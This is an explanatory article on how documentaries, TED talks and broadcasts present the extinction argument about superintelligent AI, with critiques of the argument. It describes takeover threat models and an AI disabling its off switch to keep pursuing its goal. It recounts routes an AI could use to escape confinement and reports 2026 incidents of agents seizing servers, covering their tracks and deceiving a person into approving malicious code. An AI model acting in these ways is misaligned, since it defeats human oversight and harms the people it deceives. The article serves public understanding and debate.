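# AI extinction risk in documentaries, TED talks and television

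## The extinction argument and the formats that carried it

Since about 2009, documentary films, TED talks, news programmes, comedy shows, broadcast lectures and televised hearings have told mass audiences that advanced artificial intelligence might end or disempower humanity. The warning concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. People who take it seriously speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a broadcaster who takes up the subject has a chain of reasoning to convey and no event to report. In plain form the chain runs as follows:

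1. AI systems may become much smarter than people.
2. The goals of such a system may not match human goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep itself running.
4. People may then be unable to correct or stop it, and may lose their future or their lives.

Call this the extinction argument.

### The steps and their critics

Philosophers divide the argument into smaller steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gave a leading academic version, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out as six premises with a deadline of 2070: (1) powerful AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems seek power over people; (5)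 the problem grows until humanity loses all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Critics of the argument's first step doubt that anyone can build a machine powerful enough to disempower humanity, at least on that schedule. Others complain that the machine's powers have no stated limit. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a September 2026 CNN wire story carried by Scripps News, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Eric Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said they were fine for casual conversation but useless for legislation.

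In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise. He called this the orthogonality thesis. His examples included an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about maximising the number of paperclips. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how likely it is. On likelihood, proponents point to the ways training goes wrong. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

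Thorstad, who recounts both cases, accepts that such failures happen but disputes the leap in scale from them to catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, and many of the known failures come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI may know quite well what people want and still not do it, as Turner (2022) had already argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that a language model may express a desire for power merely because its training data contains similar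 text, and the same could be true of GPT-4o's refusal.

The argument depends mostly on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. A machine built to calculate pi, for example, can compute more digits if it has more hardware and stays switched on. Bostrom listed five such intermediate aims: self-preservation, protection of the present goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not be safe. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could, if nothing else competed for its effort, keep consuming resources to check and recheck that it had made exactly 32. In this argument, an AI could kill humans without hating them, because they might threaten its goal and are made of matter it could use for something else.

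Thorstad objects that the name "instrumental convergence" covers several claims: that power would help an agent reach many goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports an extinction warning, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example is a good one, but it depends on Thorstad's scruples, and the argument's step about goals leaves in doubt whether a machine would have any. He finds that the mathematical theorems on power-seeking, including one by Turner and colleagues, do not establish the last claim either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that Thorstad and Gallow, a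 fellow sceptic, point to a lack of support for the claim but do not claim a comprehensive case against it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a test on language-model checkpoints, similarly holds that the safety concern survives but that its defenders need to provide more evidence.

The objection most people come up with on their own is that we could switch the AI off. Turner answers that an AI smarter than any human would also have thought of that and prepared for it, and that extinction leaves no room for trial and error. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the usefulness of self-preservation is not enough to show that shutdown would fail catastrophically. That conclusion needs strong further premises, which have yet to be precisely stated and supported. Engineers raise more practical obstacles. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,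 told CNN in the Scripps News story that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Xing pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but laws and supply controls keep the weapons themselves rare. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book predicting extinction, replied that the AI he fears could start from almost nothing and would not need anyone's existing weapons. Critics complain that no fact about today's safeguards could refute that claim.

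### Extinction risk and algorithmic harm

Algorithmic harm is damage done by software already in use, such as biased face recognition or addictive feeds. It requires no superintelligence, and reporters can interview its victims. Extinction risk concerns everyone at once and rests on inference about machines that do not exist yet. Deliberate misuse is a third category. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, distinguishes AI agents that pursue their own goals from a malicious person who uses a capable AI to design viruses. Such misuse could kill on an enormous scale even if the AI had no misaligned goal, so refuting the extinction argument would not rule it out.

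The two camps disagree mostly about which risks deserve attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found bold and often unsubstantiated claims, and asked researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) granted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued for addressing more urgent harms first, since researchers' resources are limited. Bareis and colleagues searched the journals in September 2024 and left out the books and blogs where, they say, much of this debate takes place. Their criticism therefore applies more directly to the academic literature than to the case made by its best-known advocates. Putting present harms first also doesn't settle how likely extinction is, since a person can believe both that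 face recognition deserves a law this year and that superintelligence might kill everyone.

### Why the argument resists the screen

The extinction argument is hard to film partly because of what it claims. Bostrom held that one can predict a superintelligence's intermediate aims but not its specific actions, which leaves a film-maker with little to shoot. A film-maker can borrow from *The Terminator*, but, as the explainer in Hindustan Times notes, so-called doomers (an informal and often hostile label for people who expect catastrophe from AI) are not usually worried about robots that set out to exterminate people. A film-maker can also stage a single scenario, such as an engineered virus, but critics can then attack that scenario. Xing, for instance, compared automated virus-making to building with Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole. Freethink's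 *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, which showed no scene, only the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted.

Until recently there was no past case to show either. The 2023 review found the theoretical argument for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example. By September 2026 reporters could describe how a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, taken control of servers and tried to cover its tracks, and how Anthropic's agents had escaped from a British government test and tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code. These incidents bear on the last two steps of the argument because the agents acquired resources and evaded control. They do not show a system seeking power over humanity, and Business Today's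 *Could AI really kill us all?*, which relays an analysis by MIT Technology Review, describes current systems as far from being able to cause extinction.

There is no agreed probability of extinction from AI. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026), a Hungarian news item, reports both an estimate of 99.9 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and a figure of 5 per cent from a survey of more than 2,700 AI specialists. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the survey, says that the disagreement is more about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20. The figures in circulation also measure different things, although on a television caption they look like competing estimates of the same risk. Yampolskiy means extinction within a hundred years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic,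 gave a figure of over 10 per cent for the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies.

The number of premises accounts for some of the spread. If a viewer gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 53 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, that falls to 12 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, to less than 2 per cent. Two people who differ only moderately on each premise can therefore end up far apart on the conclusion. A sound bite lasts a few seconds, which is long enough to give the final figure but not the steps that produced it.

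### What each format has to choose

Anyone presenting the argument on stage or screen must decide who speaks, which analogy to use for an event that can't be filmed, which number to cite, who will present the opposing view and what to ask of the audience. Philipp Grüll's German documentary for the broadcaster BR, *KI – Die letzte Erfindung der Menschheit?* ("AI: humanity's last invention?"), illustrates several of these choices. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI*, its speakers include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots; his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio; and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. They speak with more authority on how AI systems work than on whether, say, police and customs officers could stop a machine from equipping a laboratory.

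In the film, Hinton says that people would be to a superintelligence what apes are to people. Audiences can grasp this comparison immediately, and it conveys both the difference in intelligence and the loss of control. It leaves out the question of goals, even though what happens to apes depends a good deal on what humans want. He also says that if human history were a single day, we would probably be in its last second, which conveys urgency but adds no premise to the extinction argument.

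Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, is the only interviewee in the film with a relaxed view of the risk, and Hinton responds that LeCun hugely underestimates it. Broadcasters have long worried about false balance, which means giving two positions equal airtime in a way that misstates how the evidence or expert opinion divides. Including only one sceptic among many worried guests can misstate it in the other direction. The kind of opponent matters as much as the number, because each frames the story differently, changing what it is about, who is to blame and what should be done. LeCun argues that people will keep AI under control. David Sacks, an investor who informally advises President Trump, accuses Anthropic of talking up the danger to burden smaller competitors with rules. A researcher on algorithmic harm would say that the programme has picked the wrong subject.

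The request is often the least developed part of the extinction argument. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to the training of certain AI systems. That May, hundreds of technology leaders backed a 22-word statement asking the world to rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Michigan Public, 2023). Neither gave people watching at home anything to do.

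### Three waves of attention

Public attention to the argument has come in bursts:

- **2014 to 2018.** The film *Transcendence* prompted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists to warn in *The Independent* in May 2014 against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's first warnings came the same year.
- **2023.** OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put a capable chatbot in everyone's hands, and by the end of May the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement had followed.
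- **2026.** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, after the Hugging Face attack had given such warnings a recent case to point to.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traced the subject's earlier history in the British press and found her search terms first used in 2007, in an article about a BBC4 series. American newspapers took it up later. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports a count of "apocalypse" stories in three leading papers from 1980 to 2023: AI was practically absent through 2015 and overtook nuclear war for the first time in 2023. *Existential risk I don't get it*, a sceptic's letter, likens the later fears to those Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced a decade before, but concedes that the later ones were more intense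 and had the backing of prominent scientists. In September 2026, three broadcasters covered the question within a fortnight: NPR in Brumfiel's (2026) *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, WNYC in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, and CBS News in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*

Extinction did not come to dominate coverage of AI after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a real but small rise in the share of danger-related language, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent. In the Swedish press, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term ones, and most articles made no central argument about risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares countries, found that coverage emphasised socioeconomic and environmental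 risks. These studies examined written articles, and television may have divided its time differently.

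## Early TED talks on superintelligence, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, four speakers presented the extinction argument at conferences held by TED, an American organisation that also publishes films of the talks. They were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014; Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Each had less than eighteen minutes to present a book-length argument, and they left out different parts of it.

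### How TED prepares and distributes talks

TED limits talks to "18 minutes (or less)", according to its video description for Russell's *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). Its staff coach speakers beforehand and ask each to build the talk around one idea. Russell came close to stating his outright when he told the audience that the one thing to remember was that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and that they should repeat it to themselves three times a day.

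TED then uses sponsors' money to publish the film free of charge, and thanks the sponsors on its page for Russell's talk. Volunteers translate the subtitles and other volunteers review them. VoiceTube, a language-learning site, prints the Chinese text of Russell's talk with the names of its translator and reviewer. A reviewer of Indonesian subtitles rejected one version of *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a talk in which Grady Booch of IBM took the opposite side from the other four speakers.

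The short description under each video can change what the talk seems to be about. TED's description of Russell's talk presents the problem as how to harness superintelligent AI "while also preventing the catastrophe of robotic takeover". Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), the announcement from Russell's own research centre, uses nearly the same words but replaces the takeover with the concern that people might use such systems "in ways we'd regret". Russell spoke mostly about a machine that does exactly what its makers asked, which is a different problem from machine takeover or human misuse.

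### Bostrom and the badly chosen goal

Bostrom's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, which went online on 27 April 2015, begins its case for superintelligence by comparing two apes. Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, have much the same kind of brain. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from their common ancestor, too few for evolution to have added much that was complicated. Bostrom concludes that fairly minor changes to the brain must have taken us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and that another change in what does the thinking could matter as much.

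He then compared brains with computers. A transistor switches billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 firings for a neuron, and a computer can fill a warehouse instead of having to fit inside a skull. Bostrom had also surveyed AI experts on when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do almost any job as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, but he added that nobody knows. He didn't expect progress to pause at the human level, because the gap between a village idiot and Witten looks large only to people. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Bostrom advised, quoted this passage when it announced the talk.

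Bostrom's central example was an AI with the goal of making people smile. While the system is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it can achieve its goal more effectively by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles. Similarly, a machine given a hard mathematical problem could turn the planet into a computer and treat people as a threat to the calculation. Bostrom called these cartoon examples and said their general lesson was that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result.

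Midas got what he asked for, so the fable suits a badly chosen instruction or training reward. It fits less well with Bostrom's remark a few minutes earlier that researchers had stopped writing knowledge into machines by hand and now built systems that learn. A system that learns can end up with a goal that nobody chose, like the agent that was supposed to open chests but hoarded keys.

Bostrom answered the objection that people could simply switch the machine off by pointing out that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, though "they certainly had reasons". He described ways to confine an AI and ways it might escape, such as through a software bug, an employee who is talked into handing over her password, or a faked malfunction that brings the programmers in to look. He did not explain how an AI that had escaped from a laboratory would gain control of the world, and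 said only that "in some scenarios" it would get what it wants.

Bostrom had no faith in containment, so he wanted an AI that used its intelligence to learn what people value and was motivated to pursue it. He was fairly optimistic that this could work. He asked for a solution to the control problem before anyone needed it, which is a job for mathematicians and computer scientists.

### Harris's twenty thousand years in a week

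Harris gave his talk in June 2016, and he began with the audience's feelings. A talk that predicted famine for their grandchildren would horrify them, he said, but death by science fiction is fun, and he could not summon the right emotion himself. Anyone who doubted that superintelligence was coming had to find a fault in one of three assumptions, which Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, gave as follows:

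1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand anywhere near the peak of intelligence.

All three assumptions are about whether superintelligence will arrive, not what goals it would have, so a person can accept them all and still doubt that anything bad will happen. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a friendly summary for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, presented the assumptions only as reasons to think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

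Harris illustrated the danger with ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step over them, but when ants are in the way of a new building, people annihilate them "without a qualm". He said that a machine far more competent than its makers could treat us with the same disregard, and that even the slightest divergence between its goals and ours could destroy us. Thorstad's objection about the system that overvalues green tea applies here, since most slight divergences are harmless. The comparison also ignores that engineers will have at least some influence over what an AI is trying to do, whereas ants had no part in making people.

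His most memorable passage was a piece of arithmetic. Electronic circuits, he said, run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would still think a million times faster than they do. One week of running then amounts to a million weeks of thought:

1,000,000 weeks ÷ 52 weeks a year ≈ 19,200 years

Harris rounded this to 20,000. The multiplier is reasonable by Bostrom's figures. A processor running at a billion cycles a second is five million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second, and light travels three million times faster than a nerve signal moving at 100 metres per second.

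It is doubtful that a computer with parts a million times faster than neurons would also think a million times faster. A brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, and a computer may need many steps to match what they do in one. If it needed a thousand, its speed advantage would fall from a million to a thousand, and a week would yield about 19 years of thinking instead of 19,000.

A year of thinking also does not always produce a year of progress, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, even a machine that thought infinitely fast would need a year to finish it. Harris's figure is most plausible for mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting, and least plausible for medicine, although he named Alzheimer's disease and cancer among the reasons people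 would build these machines.

Harris's conclusion about supervision still holds after the corrections. He asked how anyone could understand, let alone constrain, a mind that made this sort of progress, and a supervisor could not keep up with even 19 years of work every week. But the calculation doesn't show what goals the machine would have. A team of researchers working a million times faster might produce wonderful results if it had good intentions. Harris considered that case too, and feared mass unemployment and a war over who would own the machine. He said a lead of six months would be a lead of 500,000 years. The multiplication is right, but the lead would be that large in practice only if the winner's machine ran at full speed throughout and all its thinking could be put to use.

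Harris presented the audience with two doors. Behind the first, progress in AI stops for good, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid or President Justin Bieber. Behind the second, progress continues until machines improve themselves. He said that there was "no brake to pull" and didn't consider that governments might decide to stop or slow the work, so he had little to ask for. He admitted that he had no solution, recommended that more people think about the problem, and proposed something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. Davey's otherwise thorough summary omits the Manhattan Project proposal.

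### Russell and the off switch

Russell also began with the worry that it may be unwise to make something smarter than yourself. He called this the gorilla problem, because the gorillas' ancestors did so a few million years ago and gorillas are now worse off for it. To show that the fear did not begin with Elon Musk, he quoted the computing pioneers Alan Turing, from 1951, and Norbert Wiener, from 1960. He said that stopping AI research would solve the problem, but that as an AI researcher he was "not having that".

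Stuart Russell illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has reason to disable its own off switch, and perhaps to taser the other customers in Starbucks, because it can't deliver coffee once somebody has switched it off. The example explains more than Harris's ants because it shows how bad behaviour follows from the goal, while the ants show only how the strong may treat the weak.

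Russell was alone among the four in presenting a worked-out remedy, which consisted of three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, meaning whatever people would prefer their lives to be like.
2. The robot does not know what those values are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

The first principle drops a rule from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, that a robot must protect its own existence. In a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called that rule strictly unnecessary. The second principle protects the off switch. Russell told the audience that a theorem proved such a robot beneficial, but he left out the mathematics.

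A small example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A robot is about to do something for its owner. It calculates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance that it costs her 10. The robot has three options:

- **Act at once.** The average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is 0.
- **Leave the switch to her.** She allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

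The robot's only goal is her benefit, so it does best by keeping the switch working. If it were certain that the action was good, her veto would add nothing and the robot would have no reason to preserve it. Russell could therefore say that its incentive to do so depends directly on how uncertain it is.

The calculation assumes that the owner always makes the right choice. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, leaving the decision to her is worth 5 points instead of 6. If she gets it wrong four times in ten, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she gets it wrong more often than that, the robot does better to ignore her. Russell accepted this consequence. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him why a robot could not simply obey any human who tried to switch it off, Russell called this a terrible idea. He gave the example of a five-year-old riding to preschool in a self-driving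 car, who should not be able to turn it off while it's moving. The answer is sensible for cars, but it is a problem for the larger argument, because a superintelligence might consider adults no more fit to switch it off than the child is to switch off the car.

Anderson also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its goals. Russell replied that the robot is meant to learn, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. The whole scheme depends on this, because a robot that became certain of something false about human wishes would no longer have a reason to let anyone correct it. Russell's only explanation of how to prevent this was that the robot's designers would build it to interpret the evidence correctly.

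Russell acknowledged other difficulties. People's choices don't always reveal what they want. For example, Lee Sedol, the Go champion who had lost to a computer, made losing moves without wishing to lose. People's wishes also conflict. He imagined a digital assistant that delays the secretary-general's plane so that its owner can attend his anniversary dinner, and a household robot that abandons its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need it more. He did not explain how to give a real system the first principle, a subject for which he had more room in his later Reith Lectures for the BBC.

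Russell did not ask general viewers to do anything, though he said his field was looking for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers. He also thought market pressure would help. He said that if one domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the domestic robot industry would be finished, so companies have every reason to get human values right long before superintelligence. This incentive is real, but it applies only to failures that customers notice and survive.

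### Tegmark's rocket

Tegmark (2018) gave the most hopeful of the four talks, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He borrowed its central metaphor, a rocket, from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A rocket needs a powerful engine, but its crew must also be able to steer it and know where they want to go.

Tegmark illustrated AI's growing power with a landscape in which the height of the ground represents how hard a task is for AI, and a rising sea represents what AI can already do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, arrives when the water covers everything. After that, he said, AI might drive its own progress and leave human intelligence far behind. Tegmark was the only one of the four speakers to name a researcher who disagreed about the timing, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected AGI to take hundreds of years. He contrasted Brooks's view with that of Demis Hassabis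 of Google DeepMind and with surveys in which most AI researchers expected AGI within decades.

On steering, Tegmark argued that people had always learned from their mistakes. They invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, the car and then the seat belt. He warned that with AGI the first mistake might be the last, and recommended thinking through everything that could go wrong, as NASA did before Apollo 11. But NASA had redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in 1967. If even such careful engineers needed a disaster to learn from, the comparison supports Tegmark's worry more than it supports the solution he proposed.

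The extinction argument took up less than a minute of the seventeen-minute talk. Tegmark said that people wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they were "evil rhinoceros haters". To avoid ending up like the rhinos, he said, people must get machines to understand, adopt and keep human goals. He didn't describe how to do any of these. He spent much of the remaining time on futures people could aim for, including a superintelligence that people keep locked up "like an enslaved god", machines that replace humanity as its worthy descendants, and a friendly AI whose values match ours. When he listed what might happen if people bumbled into AGI unprepared, he mentioned extinction last, after dictatorship, inequality and surveillance.

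Tegmark made the most practical requests of the four speakers, ones a voter could put to a politician. He picked three of the 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California: avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, reducing the inequality that AI may cause, and investing much more in safety research. But like the others, he did not ask anyone to stop building AGI. He said that staying at today's level of technology would be suicide "from a cosmic perspective", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose idea of friendly AI Tegmark praised, called for a halt in a 2023 TED talk.

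### Booch and the researchers who disagreed

Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, gave the opposing talk, a ten-minute speech at TED@IBM.

Booch's first argument was that engineers now teach such systems rather than program them, and pass on their values in doing so. In his view, training a legal assistant on a body of law also gives it the mercy and justice in that law. This does not follow, because a system could learn to recognise mercy without wanting to show it. Bostrom had also proposed machines that learn human values, but Booch did not address his warning that those values would have to hold in situations nobody had been able to test.

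His better argument was that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could threaten the crew only because it controlled the whole ship. A superintelligence would need the same control over the world, and nobody was building a machine that had it. This argument directly addresses the step that Bostrom had skipped, from knowing to doing. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 weakens it somewhat, because OpenAI's agents took control of servers that nobody had put them in charge of, although controlling servers is far less than controlling an economy. Russell later used the same film to argue nearly the opposite. He said that the astronaut could switch HAL off only because he outwitted it, and that people might not be so lucky with a superintelligence.

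Booch said he had no time to unpack all of Bostrom's argument, and he summarised it poorly. He described machines that develop an insatiable thirst for information and eventually discover goals contrary to human needs. In Bostrom's examples, people supply the goal at the start, and the machine's pursuit of resources follows from it. Booch also said, as reassurance, that a superintelligence would have to compete with us for resources, but Bostrom would have called that competition the problem. Booch's closing joke, that "we can always unplug them", got a laugh but did not address the reply about chimpanzees and Neanderthals. Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind* summarised his case in 2017 and asked whether he was too optimistic about the innocence of superintelligent AI.

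Many others in the field agreed with Booch that the subject was a distraction. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, published in November 2015, reported that the people who thought AI was no problem tended to work in AI, and that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral dilemmas. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Harris quoted another researcher's remark that worrying about AI safety was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and answered that a distant date is no comfort when nobody knows how long the safety work will take. His answer addresses the timing but not the objection that Bostrom's views are implausible. The warmest notices came from the speakers' own circle. Bostrom advised CSER, Russell's centre announced his talk, and Tegmark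 had co-founded the institute that published Davey's summary.

### View counts

A subtitle site that took its data from TED until 12 January 2020 preserved TED's view counts for all five talks. The counts measure plays of the video rather than individual viewers, and the site may have copied the pages on different days.

| Speaker | Event | Views, no later than 12 January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | TEDSummit, 2016 | 5,024,015 |
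| Bostrom | TED2015 | 4,632,705 |
| Booch | TED@IBM | 2,866,438 |
| Russell | TED2017 | 1,465,832 |
| Tegmark | TED2018 | 1,409,007 |

TED's page for Harris's talk showed 6,197,515 views in May 2024, up 23 per cent from the earlier count, and its page for Tegmark's showed 1,663,696 in June 2026, up 18 per cent. Both increases cover periods that include the release of ChatGPT, so most of the views came before the public had a capable chatbot.

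Booch's reassuring talk drew about twice as many views as either Russell's or Tegmark's warning. Harris had the least technical background of the speakers and Russell the most, but Harris's talk drew more than three times as many views as Russell's. Harris already had a popular podcast and five bestselling books, so it is unclear from the view counts how much of his audience was due to his argument rather than his existing following.

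## TED talks on AI catastrophe after ChatGPT

TED held its 2023 conference in Vancouver less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and devoted a session to AI. Most of the audience raised their hands when asked whether the technology excited them, and again when asked whether it scared them, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened the session by demonstrating the company's products. The fourth speaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told the audience that everyone would die if people built superintelligence.

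### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, began by explaining that he had learned only on the Friday before that TED wanted him there, so he had no slides and six minutes. He had worked on alignment since 2001 and had more or less founded the field, he said, and he considered himself to have failed. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. Engineers nudge enormous tables of numbers until the results improve.
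2. Companies will at some point build something smarter than humanity. Nobody can calculate when, but his "wild guess" was after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.
3. Rewarding a system for good answers and penalising it for bad ones does not produce a mind that still wants good things once it is smarter than its trainers.
4. The first AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ from earlier ones in ways that matter, so methods that used to work may break.
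5. A failure at that point kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it and try again.

Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem with unlimited time and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither.

The third step is the most disputed, and he spent hardly any time on it. He said he would have explained the reasons with more time, and told the audience to look up one of his essays. Thorstad's objection to inferring fatal goals from imperfect ones also applies here.

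Yudkowsky told the audience they didn't have to believe his exact predictions, only to expect that something so unprecedented would not go well on the first critical try. This is the most persuasive part of the talk, since most people know that new machines rarely work the first time. But it assumes that no smaller failure will come early enough and resemble the fatal one closely enough to teach engineers what they need to know. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gave engineers a smaller failure to study. They may still learn the wrong lessons from it, as his fourth step implies, but he had no time to defend that step.

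He used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to explain why he could not describe the catastrophe in advance. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does, but a spectator who can't predict them still knows who will win. He expected an uncaring entity to find and use a quick, reliable way to kill people, not robot armies with glowing red eyes.

The chess comparison lets a speaker talk about defeat without defending a particular scenario. However, chess gives both players the same pieces, while an AI would start without land, factories or an army. A decent club player can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and both rooks. Whether an AI wins depends partly on how much it can acquire before anyone stops it, which the comparison leaves out.

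Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. The best he could suggest was an international coalition to ban large AI training runs. It would have to track all sales of GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, monitor every data centre, and be willing to risk a shooting conflict between nations to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He did not expect any of this to happen. He saw some hope in reports that people outside the technology industry were understanding the point faster than people inside it.

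### Questions about how, why and what measures

The questions took up nearly half of the published video. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, first asked for one or two ways in which an AI could escape from the internet and gain control of real resources. Yudkowsky answered with another analogy, saying that if someone sent the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, people might be able to build it but would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the law of nature it relies on. He said an AI might also use laws that we have not discovered, including laws about how the human brain works.

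He then gave some possibilities anyway. An AI might be extremely persuasive, or it might design a virus that gives people a cold and also makes them easier to persuade. It might build tiny non-biological machines from materials with much stronger bonds than proteins have. He mentioned existing designs for artificial red blood cells made of sapphire that would hold a hundred times as much oxygen as natural ones. He said that the further he went, the harder it would be to follow him, and a listener who knew no chemistry indeed could not tell which proposals were serious.

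Anderson then asked why an AI without envy or anger would want to do such things. Yudkowsky replied by describing instrumental convergence without using the term. He said a system that always wanted more tiny molecular squiggles could kill people as a side effect of using up material or all the chemical energy on Earth, or to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

This was the step most worth explaining to newcomers, and the audience heard it only because Anderson asked.

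In his last question, Anderson said that some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky's views could justify extreme acts, and asked where he drew the line. Yudkowsky said he had never proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work. He said that only states and international agreements could succeed, and that all such agreements tend in the end to rest on force.

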